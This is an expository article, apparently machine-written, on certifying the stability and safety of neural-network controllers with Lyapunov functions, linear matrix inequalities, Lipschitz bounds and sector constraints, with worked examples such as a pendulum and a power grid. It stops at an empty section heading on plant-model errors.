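# Stability and safety certificates for learned controllers: Lipschitz bounds, incremental quadratic constraints and control barrier functions

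## What does it mean to certify a learned controller?

A learned controller, which machine-learning researchers also call a policy, is a function with trained parameters, usually a neural network, that maps measurements of a machine to control inputs such as motor torques or steering angles. Engineers train such controllers for robots, vehicles and power systems, often by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise a reward over many simulated trials. Success in every trial does not guarantee success in untested situations. Control theory can sometimes provide a guarantee through a certificate, which is a mathematical object, such as a function or a matrix, whose properties prove a claim about the machine and the controller running together.

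The theory of Lyapunov functions, the best-known kind of certificate, is more than a century old, but general numerical methods for finding them are much newer. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) date these methods to the last decade or so and write that people previously designed Lyapunov functions by hand, which took a good deal of intuition and luck.

### The plant, the policy and the loop

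Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and they describe it by a mathematical model. In discrete time the model is a rule for the next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of numbers such as angles and speeds, and u(k) is the control input, which the policy π sets as u(k) = π(x(k)). Substituting this into the model gives the closed loop, in which the plant and controller affect each other: x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) shorten the right-hand side to g(x(k)) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, and most of the claims below concern only g.

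The usual small example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at the pivot must keep upright. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) use a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor that supplies at most 0.7 newton metres of torque. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity. Their controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning on a model with time steps of 0.02 seconds. They held the network's biases at zero during training so that an upright rod at rest receives no torque and stays upright. A state that the closed loop maps to itself, as it does this one, is called an equilibrium.

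Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.74 newton metres (0.15 × 9.81 × 0.5) on this rod, slightly more than the motor's limit. The motor's maximum torque balances gravity at a tilt of about 72 degrees. A rod released at rest from any larger tilt falls, whatever torque the network outputs. Any guarantee about this pendulum must therefore specify the starting states it covers.

In the standard definitions, we shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is x = 0. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium.

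These ideas can be worked out by hand for a loop with one state and one neuron. Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), whose state grows in magnitude by 20% per step without control, and the policy π(x) = −tanh(x), whose output is at most 1 in magnitude. The closed loop is g(x) = 1.2x − tanh(x). A trajectory starting at 4.9 moves to 4.88 and converges to zero, while one starting at 5.1 moves to 5.12 and diverges. The boundary lies just under 5, where the neuron's nearly saturated output cancels the growth of 0.2x.

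### Why a decreasing function proves convergence

A Lyapunov function V assigns to each state a number that behaves like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and within some region it decreases at every step: V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the equilibrium. (In continuous time, which Dawson and colleagues use, the time derivative of V takes the place of the difference.)

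Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) give the proof for continuous V and g in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*. Take a closed and bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ inside the region. No trajectory that starts in this set can leave it, since V would have to rise above ρ, so the set is called forward invariant. Along the trajectory V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay among the states with V between c and ρ. On that set, which excludes the equilibrium, the drop in V per step has some smallest value γ > 0. After more than ρ/γ steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So c is zero, and the state converges to the equilibrium, the only point where V is zero.

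For the one-neuron loop, V(x) = x² is a valid certificate. It decreases exactly when |1.2x − tanh(x)| < |x|, which holds for every nonzero x up to the boundary just under 5 in magnitude. Here the certificate recovers the whole region of attraction because the system has only one dimension. In general, the set V(x) ≤ ρ is only part of the true region, so the literature calls it an inner approximation.

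Li and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1, which directly implies that after k steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls below one percent of that value in 44 steps. Their software examines only a box of states, and the certified set is the part of V(x) < ρ inside the box. In discrete time a trajectory jumps, so it could land outside the box at a point the software hasn't checked, even though V is below ρ there. Their condition therefore also requires g(x) to lie in the box.

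### Stability is not safety

Neither stability nor safety implies the other. Stability means that the state returns to the equilibrium, while safety means that it never enters a forbidden set, such as a wall, another vehicle or an excessive temperature.

The loop x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) converges to 0 from every starting state. From 4 it goes to −2, then 1, then −0.5. If there is a wall at −1.5, the first step goes through it, so the loop is stable but unsafe from that starting state. The loop x(k+1) = −2x(k), with its values limited to the range from −1 to 1, goes from 0.1 to −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1, and then alternates between −1 and 1. It never reaches the wall, but its equilibrium is unstable. A pendulum with a controller like this would keep rocking from side to side.

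Forward invariance connects stability and safety. To prove safety, it is enough to find a forward invariant set that contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones. Every set V(x) ≤ ρ from the Lyapunov argument is forward invariant, so, as Dawson and colleagues point out, a Lyapunov function also provides a family of safety certificates. In the halving loop, any start closer to zero than 1.5 is provably safe, because the distance from zero never grows. Invariance does not imply stability, since a state can stay inside an invariant set without settling anywhere. Barrier functions, the usual tool for safety, prove invariance without proving convergence.

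### Proof and test

A certificate guarantees that, for every state in a region and every disturbance in a class, the model with this particular network behaves as claimed. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition that covers both all the states and all the disturbances. Suppose a disturbance w enters the closed loop at each step and, for every w in its class, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + d. If d ≤ κρ, then a state with V(x) ≤ ρ has a next value of at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ is therefore forward invariant under every admissible sequence of disturbances. A state that starts in the set stays there, but it need not converge, because the disturbance may never stop.

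In the one-neuron loop, add a disturbance w to the next state. From |x| ≤ 4, the undisturbed next state has magnitude at most 1.2 × 4 − tanh(4) = 3.80, so the state stays within 4 forever under any sequence of disturbances with |w| ≤ 0.19. A constant disturbance of 0.3 drives a state that starts at 4 away without limit, but this does not contradict the certificate, which covers only |w| ≤ 0.19. Yin and colleagues similarly define a robust region of attraction, for errors in the plant model, as the set of starting states from which the loop converges for every perturbation in a given set.

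Testing a controller, rather than certifying it, bounds its probability of failure. Suppose a tester draws starting states and disturbances at random, and each run fails with unknown probability p. Then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n.

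This bound is weak for rare failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to autonomous cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that autonomous cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. Under the 3/n rule, that gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate.

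The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If the tester starts the one-neuron loop 3,000 times from states drawn uniformly between −4.5 and 4.5, every run converges, and the tester can put the failure probability below one in a thousand. If the starting states are drawn between −6 and 6, about one run in six diverges with the same controller.

A clean record also means little unless the runs were long enough for a failure to appear. Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects of treatments, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two further questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers follow, for how long? Both questions apply to controllers. When the one-neuron loop starts at exactly 5, it is less than 0.02 from that point after twenty steps and more than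 4 away after fifty. A tester who stopped at twenty would probably record that the controller holds its position.

Testing still has some advantages over proof. A test on the real machine needs no model, and one failed run is enough to refute a universal claim. A proof covers infinitely many states at once, but only states of the model.

### Linear matrix inequalities

The Lyapunov condition is an inequality for each of infinitely many states. Much of the field rests on a case where a single condition on a matrix replaces them all. Let the closed loop be linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k), and look for a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. Then

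V(Ax) − V(x) = xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x

A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if yᵀMy > 0 for every nonzero vector y, and negative definite if yᵀMy < 0 for every such y. So V is a Lyapunov function exactly when P is positive definite and AᵀPA − P is negative definite. Both matrices depend linearly on the unknown entries of P. A condition of this kind is called a linear matrix inequality (LMI).

A Lyapunov function for a small linear loop can be found by hand. Suppose the two states follow x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + x₂(k) and x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k). The obvious candidate, V = x₁² + x₂², fails because V rises from 1 to 1.25 when the loop moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). Weighting the second state by a number p gives V = x₁² + px₂². The matrix AᵀPA − P then has diagonal entries −0.75 and 1 − 0.75p and off-diagonal entry 0.5. It is negative definite when its determinant is positive, which requires p > 16/9. With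 p = 4, the same step lowers V from 4 to 2, and V also decreases from every other nonzero state.

In larger problems, a computer does the search by semidefinite programming, which minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of them. The set of solutions is therefore convex, and every local optimum is also a global one. The user chooses which linear function to minimise. Yin and colleagues certify an ellipsoid of starting states, xᵀPx ≤ 1, and minimise the sum of the diagonal entries of P, because a smaller P means a larger ellipsoid.

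A neural network makes the loop nonlinear, and the formula above no longer applies directly. The way round this is to treat the neurons' outputs z as additional free variables and to add back some of what is known about them as a quadratic inequality q(x, z) ≥ 0 that the real neurons always satisfy. The solver then looks for P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

(change in V) + λq(x, z) < 0

for all x and z that are not both zero. For the outputs that the network really produces, q is non-negative, so the change in V must be negative. The inequality is linear in P and λ together, and hence again an LMI.

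### When no certificate turns up

Bof and colleagues prove that a linear loop is asymptotically stable if and only if a suitable P exists. If the LMI is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, the linear loop therefore fails to converge from some states. With a network in the loop, the LMI condition is only sufficient, so the loop may still converge from every state even if the LMI is infeasible.

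In the one-neuron loop, every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 4 converges. Suppose the proof uses only the fact that tanh(x) lies between 0 and x. A neuron that always outputs zero also satisfies this condition, and with zero control the state grows by a fifth at every step. The LMI has to cover both neurons, so it has no solution, even though the actual loop converges from this range.

Proving instability requires a separate theorem. Bof and colleagues give one that uses a function that increases at every step and is positive at states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. They also prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, every exponentially stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function. That function need not be quadratic, so a search limited to quadratic functions can miss it. Programs that check a given candidate function over a whole region can also fail to reach an answer. Li and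 colleagues describe one that searches for both a proof and a counterexample, and reports the result as inconclusive if it finds neither within its time limit.

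## Can a bound on the network's sensitivity prove that the loop is stable?

One of the simplest facts to establish about a trained network is how strongly its output reacts to a change in its input. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for the policy π if

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For the one-neuron policy −tanh(x) it is 1, the steepest slope of tanh. As Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, the Lipschitz constant of a controller bounds its gain, and control theory has a classical stability test that needs only gains.

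### The small-gain test

Let ‖u‖ now stand for the size of a whole signal u(0), u(1), and so on: the square root of the sum of its squares, which control engineers loosely call its energy. The gain of a component is the largest ratio of output energy to input energy over all input signals, starting from rest. If π(0) = 0, the Lipschitz bound gives |π(x(k))| ≤ L|x(k)| at every step, so the policy's gain is at most L. (If the equilibrium lies elsewhere, the same holds for distances from the equilibrium.)

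Suppose the plant has gain γ, so that ‖x‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + β, where β depends only on the starting state. The loop sets u = π(x) + e, where e is an outside disturbance. Substituting gives

‖x‖ ≤ γ(L‖x‖ + ‖e‖) + β

and therefore, if γL < 1,

‖x‖ ≤ (γ‖e‖ + β)/(1 − γL).

The division is valid if the sums are finite, so we apply the argument to the first N steps. The bound is the same for every N, so it holds for the whole trajectory. Without a disturbance, the squares of the states then have a finite sum, so x(k) converges to zero. This is the small-gain test, by which a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below one.

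For example, the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k), starting from rest, satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5‖x‖ + ‖u‖, so its gain is at most 2. A constant input of 1 drives the state towards 2, so ‖x‖/‖u‖ approaches 2 over a long run and the gain is exactly 2. The policy u = −c·tanh(x) has Lipschitz constant c, so the small-gain test certifies that the loop is stable for c below 0.5.

The loop is stable for c up to 1.5. Since tanh(x)/x lies between 0 and 1 for nonzero x, the next state 0.5x − c·tanh(x) is smaller in magnitude than x, and V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. Above 1.5 the equilibrium becomes unstable. With c = 2, the state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. The small-gain test fails to certify two thirds of the stabilising range.

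A Lipschitz bound ignores the sign of the feedback. The policy +c·tanh(x) has the same Lipschitz constant as −c·tanh(x), but it pushes the state away from zero, and the loop becomes unstable once c exceeds 0.5. A test that uses only the Lipschitz constant has to cover both policies, so no such test could prove stability here for c above 0.5.

For plants with many states, a computer can run the test as an LMI. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, give a form that reduces, for the scalar plant, to finding V(x) = px² such that

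(change in V) + x² − u²/L² < 0

for all x and u that are not both zero. The Lipschitz bound makes x² − u²/L² non-negative, so V must fall. With p = 2 the left side is −0.5x² + 2xu + (2 − 1/L²)u², which is negative for every such pair exactly when L < 0.5. No other p gives a larger range. The loss of the sign is visible in the formula, because the Lipschitz inequality contains the control input only as u².

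### Computing a Lipschitz bound

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Xu and Sivaranjani, *ECLipsE*, 2024), so no known algorithm is fast on every network. The small-gain test needs only an upper bound, but sampling the network's slopes at many points doesn't give one, because the steepest slope may lie between the samples.

The easiest Lipschitz bound for the whole network is the product of the norms of its weight matrices. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. The product is a valid bound because the usual activation functions, such as tanh and ReLU (which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), have slopes between 0 and 1 and so never increase the distance between two inputs.

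This product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with inputs x and −x. The result is |x|, with Lipschitz constant 1, but each of the two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2. The output layer lengthens a vector most when both neurons' outputs rise together, but the inputs x and −x always move in opposite directions. The product counts the largest amplification at every layer, even when no single signal can be amplified that much at all of them. The error compounds with depth. Ten such networks in a row still compute |x|, but the product of their norms is 1,024. Fazlyab and colleagues call bounds of this kind trivial.

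Their own method, LipSDP, keeps track of what each neuron can do. Write Δ for the difference between two runs of the network on different inputs. A neuron whose slope lies between 0 and 1 turns an input difference Δv into an output difference Δz between 0 and Δv, so Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. LipSDP searches for a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron and the smallest ρ such that

‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σλᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

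for all values of Δx and Δz. The sum is non-negative for the real network, so ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. For the network that computes |x|, set both weights and ρ to 1. The left side then equals −(Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)², which is never positive, and the bound is exactly 1.

The condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in ρ and the weights, so a semidefinite solver finds the best bound of this form. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still presents the method in its 2019 form. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed versions ranging from one weight per layer to one per pair of neurons, but a counterexample later invalidated the pairwise version.

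The difficulty is size, since the matrix in the LMI has a row for every neuron. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani went further and worked through the network one layer at a time. Each layer connects only to its neighbours, so the large matrix is zero except in the blocks on and next to its diagonal. One can check such a matrix by elimination, passing a small matrix M from layer to layer:

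M₀ = I, Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds the weights λ of its neurons. The elimination is exact, and the approximation comes from choosing each Λᵢ without taking all the later layers into account. ECLipsE chooses Λᵢ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for only one layer ahead. ECLipsE-Fast sets λ to the same value, 2/‖WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ‖, for all neurons in a layer and needs no solver.

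On the network that computes |x|, we can work out all of these bounds by hand:

| Method | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer norms | 2 | 1,024 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 32 |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 1 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 1 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 1 | 1 |

On deeper networks, Xu and Sivaranjani report computing bounds up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods, depending on which of their two algorithms they ran. Their bounds were very close to the earlier ones or better. A year later, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described methods based on LipSDP as generally much less scalable than the product of norms. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a network of 5,000 layers with 50 neurons each on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. ECLipsE did not finish within an hour, and EP-LipSDP, which recasts LipSDP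 as an eigenvalue problem without changing its optimum, ran out of memory. Refinements of ECLipsE-Fast still produced usable bounds. Controllers are rarely close to that deep, and the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues has only 64 hidden neurons, so LipSDP itself is often practical for them.

### What a better Lipschitz bound can and cannot repair

A tighter Lipschitz bound helps the small-gain test only up to a point. Wang and colleagues measured this on a simulated docking manoeuvre, in which a spacecraft of 12 kg approaches another under the control of a linear controller and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They certified an upper bound on how strongly thrust disturbances affect the spacecraft's position and velocity, so a lower number is a stronger guarantee. (Formally it is an incremental gain, which compares two runs with different disturbances.)

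With the small-gain test, the loosest Lipschitz estimator gave a bound of 2.10 and the tightest, EP-LipSDP, gave 1.79. A full semidefinite test, which puts the plant and every neuron into one LMI, gave 1.15. The full test uses the same inequalities about the neurons as LipSDP, so the drop from 1.79 to 1.15 comes from not reducing the network to a single number before connecting it to the plant.

The pattern was similar for an artificial plant with five states and a 20-layer network, with values of 11.60 for the loosest estimator, 9.82 for the tightest and 7.76 for the full test. The full test ran on a laptop with 60 layers of 50 neurons but ran out of memory with 80 layers, whereas the small-gain LMI does not grow with depth.

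### A separate bound for each partial derivative

Between a single number and a full description of every neuron, there is room for a few more numbers. In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) bound every partial derivative of the policy separately. If πᵢ is the i-th control input and xⱼ the j-th measurement, they require

lᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ ≤ hᵢⱼ

Their example is a function of two variables with outputs tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁ and sin(x₂), where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in magnitude. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first output depends only on x₁, with slopes between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second depends only on x₂, so two of the four partial derivatives are zero. A single Lipschitz bound captures none of this structure, but separate bounds on each partial derivative do. Separate bounds can also capture the sign of the feedback. The derivative of −c·tanh(x) lies between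 −c and 0, and this interval excludes the destabilising policy +c·tanh(x), which has the same Lipschitz constant.

The proof splits each control input into contributions qᵢⱼ, one for each measurement, by changing the measurements one at a time from zero to their actual values. By the mean value theorem, qᵢⱼ lies between lᵢⱼxⱼ and hᵢⱼxⱼ, so

(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0

The plant runs in continuous time, with a linear part Ax + Bu and a nonlinear remainder. The control input is the policy's output plus a signal e, the random exploration that reinforcement learning adds during training. When the remainder is zero, a semidefinite program looks for V(x) = xᵀPx and weights λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 such that

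dV/dt + Σλᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼxⱼ)(hᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) < γ‖e‖² − ‖x‖²/γ

The sum is non-negative, so we can drop it. Integrating over time from rest then shows that the energy of the state is at most γ times the energy of the exploration signal. For a fixed γ, the condition is an LMI. Jin and Lavaei start with a small γ and raise it until the solver finds a solution. To cover the nonlinear remainder, they add an integral quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality on the remainder's signals that holds when integrated over time.

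The test does not use the network's weights. Its size depends on the numbers of measurements and control inputs, and the certificate remains valid while training changes the weights, as long as the derivatives stay within their bounds. For a linear plant, Jin and Lavaei also prove that the test succeeds whenever the loop is stable for every controller in a somewhat larger class, in which each contribution qᵢⱼ may vary independently within its limits. If the test fails, some controller in that class therefore destabilises the plant, but the trained network might not.

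The policy is rescaled during training to keep it inside the certified set. If its Lipschitz bound l exceeds the certified value l°, the weight matrix of each of its n layers is multiplied by (l°/l)^(1/n). With three layers, a bound of 2 and a certified value of 1.2, each matrix is multiplied by about 0.84, which reduces the product of the norms to 1.2. The training objective also includes penalties that discourage abrupt changes in the control input.

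### Aircraft formations and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tried the method on two simulated systems. In the first, four aircraft had to get into formation, each using only its distances from its neighbours. The second was a standard model of the New England power grid with 39 buses (the nodes of the grid). Controllers adjusted the mechanical power of the generators to restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance, and each controller received data from only some of the other generators.

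| | Aircraft formation | Power grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified Lipschitz constant, single bound | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| With unused measurements set to zero derivative | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| With one-sided derivative bounds as well | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Cost with the original linear controller | 58.3 | 50.8 |
| Cost with the learned policy added | 41.0 | 23.9 |

Setting the derivatives for unused measurements to zero raised the certified constant by half in both cases. The result is still rigorous, because the controller's wiring guarantees that these derivatives are zero. The aircraft policies stayed within the resulting limit of 1.2 throughout training.

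The one-sided bounds behind 2.5 and 1.1 are weaker evidence. Jin and Lavaei noticed during training that some derivatives were almost always positive or almost always negative, so they narrowed the intervals to that sign plus a margin of about a tenth on the other side. The theorem requires these bounds to hold at every state in the region it covers, but training visits only some of those states. This matters for the grid because the observed derivatives lay in ranges that extended to 1 or −1. A derivative near either end would exceed the limit of 0.6 in magnitude, so only the certificate with one-sided bounds could cover it.

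Both certificates also assume that angles stay within limits. The aircraft must stay within 90 degrees of level, and the phase difference between generators in the grid must be at most 60 degrees. The bound on the state's energy does not by itself prove that the angles stay within these limits.

The reductions in cost, of about 30 and 53 percent, come from one typical run of each system. The comparison is lenient, at least for the aircraft, because the original linear controller was meant mainly to stabilise the formation. The training curves for the grid are more informative. Without a limit on its derivatives, the policy at first earned slightly more reward than the certified one. After about 500 iterations its performance began to fall, and it eventually lost all its gains and started to destabilise the grid, while its Lipschitz constant kept growing. The certified policy, which had the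 limit, kept its improvement.

### Plants that are unstable on their own

Jin and Lavaei's theorem requires the linear part of the plant to be stable already, meaning that its state decays to zero without the policy. The aircraft formation did not meet this condition, so Jin and Lavaei first added a linear controller to stabilise it. For the grid, they assumed that one was already in place. So in both experiments, reinforcement learning improved a loop that was stable before training.

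Refining the proof would not remove this requirement, because a certificate for all policies within the bounds must, like the LMI in the previous section, cover the policy that always outputs zero. That policy satisfies every Lipschitz bound and any set of derivative bounds whose intervals contain zero. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), the plant's gain is infinite, so the small-gain test certifies no policy.

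A linear controller can stabilize the plant. If u = −0.7x + v, the plant becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + v(k), and the small-gain test accepts any network v with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5. This works for a network trained as a correction to the linear controller, but not for the policy −tanh(x). Rewriting that policy as −0.7x plus a correction leaves a correction of 0.7x − tanh(x), whose slope approaches 0.7 far from zero and so exceeds the limit of 0.5. No other choice of linear part can work, because a stability proof based on a Lipschitz bound over all states would imply convergence from every starting state, and this loop diverges from starting states above 5.

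Some later work keeps the requirement and meets it in the same way. A spacecraft without thrust drifts, so before certifying the docking example, Wang and colleagues added a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. Like the small-gain test, their full semidefinite test needs the system to be stable without the network, because neurons with zero output also satisfy its constraints. Their model allows for thrust errors of up to 5 percent but doesn't limit the thrust itself.

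A linear controller cannot stabilise the plant from every state if the motor is too weak, as in the pendulum of Yin and colleagues. Their network has to stabilise the pendulum on its own, and their certificate covers only a region around the upright position. Within a bounded region, the magnitude of a tanh neuron's output stays above a fixed fraction of the magnitude of its input. This lower bound excludes the policy that does nothing.

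## How do quadratic constraints on the neurons give a sharper proof?

The full semidefinite test in the docking example describes the neurons with quadratic constraints. A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies, such as q(x, z) ≥ 0 in the first section.

### Separating the neurons from the weights

The first step is to rewrite the network so that all its activation functions sit in one block. Stack the inputs of all the neurons into a vector v and their outputs into a vector z. If the biases are zero, the whole network then takes the form

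v = N₁x + N₂z, u = N₃z, z = φ(v)

where φ applies the activation function to each entry of v. The matrix N₁ holds the weights of the first layer, N₂ those between hidden layers and N₃ those of the output layer. For the small network u = 3·tanh(2·tanh(x)), this gives v₁ = x, v₂ = 2z₁ and u = 3z₂. Connected to a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), the network produces the closed loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + BN₃z(k). Everything here is linear except the equations zᵢ = φ(vᵢ), and each of those involves a single scalar function that we can draw on paper.

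### Sector bounds and multipliers

A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. As one inequality,

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0

for every v. Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1].

Take again the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with the policy −c·tanh(x), for which the small-gain test stops at c = 0.5. Write z = c·tanh(x). This function lies in the sector [0, c], so z(cx − z) ≥ 0, and the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − z(k). With V(x) = x² and a number λ ≥ 0,

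(change in V) + 2λz(cx − z) = −0.75x² + 2(λc − 0.5)xz + (1 − 2λ)z²

As in the first section, V decreases if the right side is negative for all x and z that are not both zero. This holds exactly when the matrix with rows (−0.75, λc − 0.5) and (λc − 0.5, 1 − 2λ) is negative definite. At c = 1.4, λ = 0.74 works because the diagonal entries, −0.75 and −0.48, are negative and the determinant, about 0.07, is positive. At c = 1.5, the determinant equals −(1.5λ − 1)², which is never positive, so no λ works.

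For every c below 1.5, some λ works. The test therefore certifies the full range up to the true limit, three times the range of the small-gain test. The improvement comes from the product xz, whose coefficient depends on the sign of the feedback. For the policy +c·tanh(x), the same calculation gives an off-diagonal entry of λc + 0.5 and succeeds only for c below 0.5, which is again the true limit.

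Control theorists call λ a multiplier and the technique of adding weighted constraints the S-procedure. Each neuron has its own multiplier, and the solver finds all the multipliers and the matrix P of the Lyapunov function at the same time.

According to the lecture slides of Lund University's *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), Lur'e and Postnikov asked in 1944 for which linear systems and which scalar functions the loop is stable. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that checking every straight line in the sector is enough. This is true in the one-state example but false in general, as is a version that Kalman proposed in 1957. Popov's solution of 1960 led to the circle criterion, which compares the linear system's frequency response with a disc that depends on α and β. For a single nonlinearity, the circle criterion and the LMI are two forms of the same test.

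One reason for the gap between Aizerman's conjecture and a valid proof is that the sector inequality applies at each step separately, so it also allows a neuron whose function changes from one step to the next. With two or more states, such changes can destabilise a loop that every fixed line in the sector would stabilise. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) note in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the network has only one neuron. Any fast, valid test will therefore fail to certify some stable loops.

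Aizerman's idea still works for some plants. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) applies a local version to positive systems, whose states never become negative. The method needs only one sector for the whole network, which it computes by passing linear bounds through the layers.

### Sectors that hold near the equilibrium

Proving that a controller stabilizes an unstable plant requires a sector that excludes a neuron whose output is always zero. A local sector, which holds only for a limited range of inputs, excludes this neuron. For any nonzero input x between −r and r, tanh(x)/x is at least tanh(r)/r, so the sector's lower slope bound α rises from 0 to tanh(r)/r.

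This is enough to certify the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), which no Lipschitz bound can certify. For |x| ≤ 4, the lower slope is tanh(4)/4, or about 0.25. With V(x) = x², the constraint (z − 0.25x)(x − z) ≥ 0 and λ = 1, the matrix has rows (−0.06, 0.05) and (0.05, −1) and is negative definite, so V decreases wherever |x| ≤ 4. A trajectory that starts in the set x² ≤ 16 therefore stays there, where the local sector holds. The same proof works on any range |x| ≤ r for which the lower slope tanh(r)/r exceeds 0.2. This is true for r up to just under 5, which is the actual boundary of the region of attraction.

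For a full network, Yin and colleagues compute the local sectors layer by layer. The user first assumes that every first-layer neuron has an input within some distance δ of its equilibrium value. The activation function maps this interval to an interval of outputs. The largest possible input to a neuron in the next layer is the input produced by the midpoints of those output intervals, plus the sum of their half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight. If δ = 0.1 and a second-layer neuron has weights 1 and −2, the first-layer outputs lie within 0.0997 of zero and the second-layer input within 0.299. The lower slopes are about 0.997 for the first layer and 0.97 for the second. The intervals widen with each layer because the calculation ignores correlation between neurons.

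If the network has biases, the neurons' inputs may be nonzero at equilibrium. The lines bounding the sector then cross at the equilibrium point on the activation function's graph. For tanh, the lower slope is the smaller of the slopes of the two lines from that point to the graph's points at the ends of the interval.

Their first theorem combines two LMIs. One is the decrease condition, with a sector constraint and a multiplier for every neuron. The other keeps the local sectors valid. If Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights for neuron i, the largest value of Wᵢx on the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, so the second LMI requires

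WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ²

for each neuron in the first layer. The proof is then an induction over time. A state in the ellipsoid gives first-layer inputs within δ, so all the sectors hold, V decreases and the next state is in the ellipsoid again. The ellipsoid is forward invariant, and it is an inner approximation of the region of attraction.

The ellipsoid must fit inside a slab of states whose width grows with δ, but a larger δ also widens the sectors, possibly so much that no P exists. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of δ values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

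### Errors in the plant model

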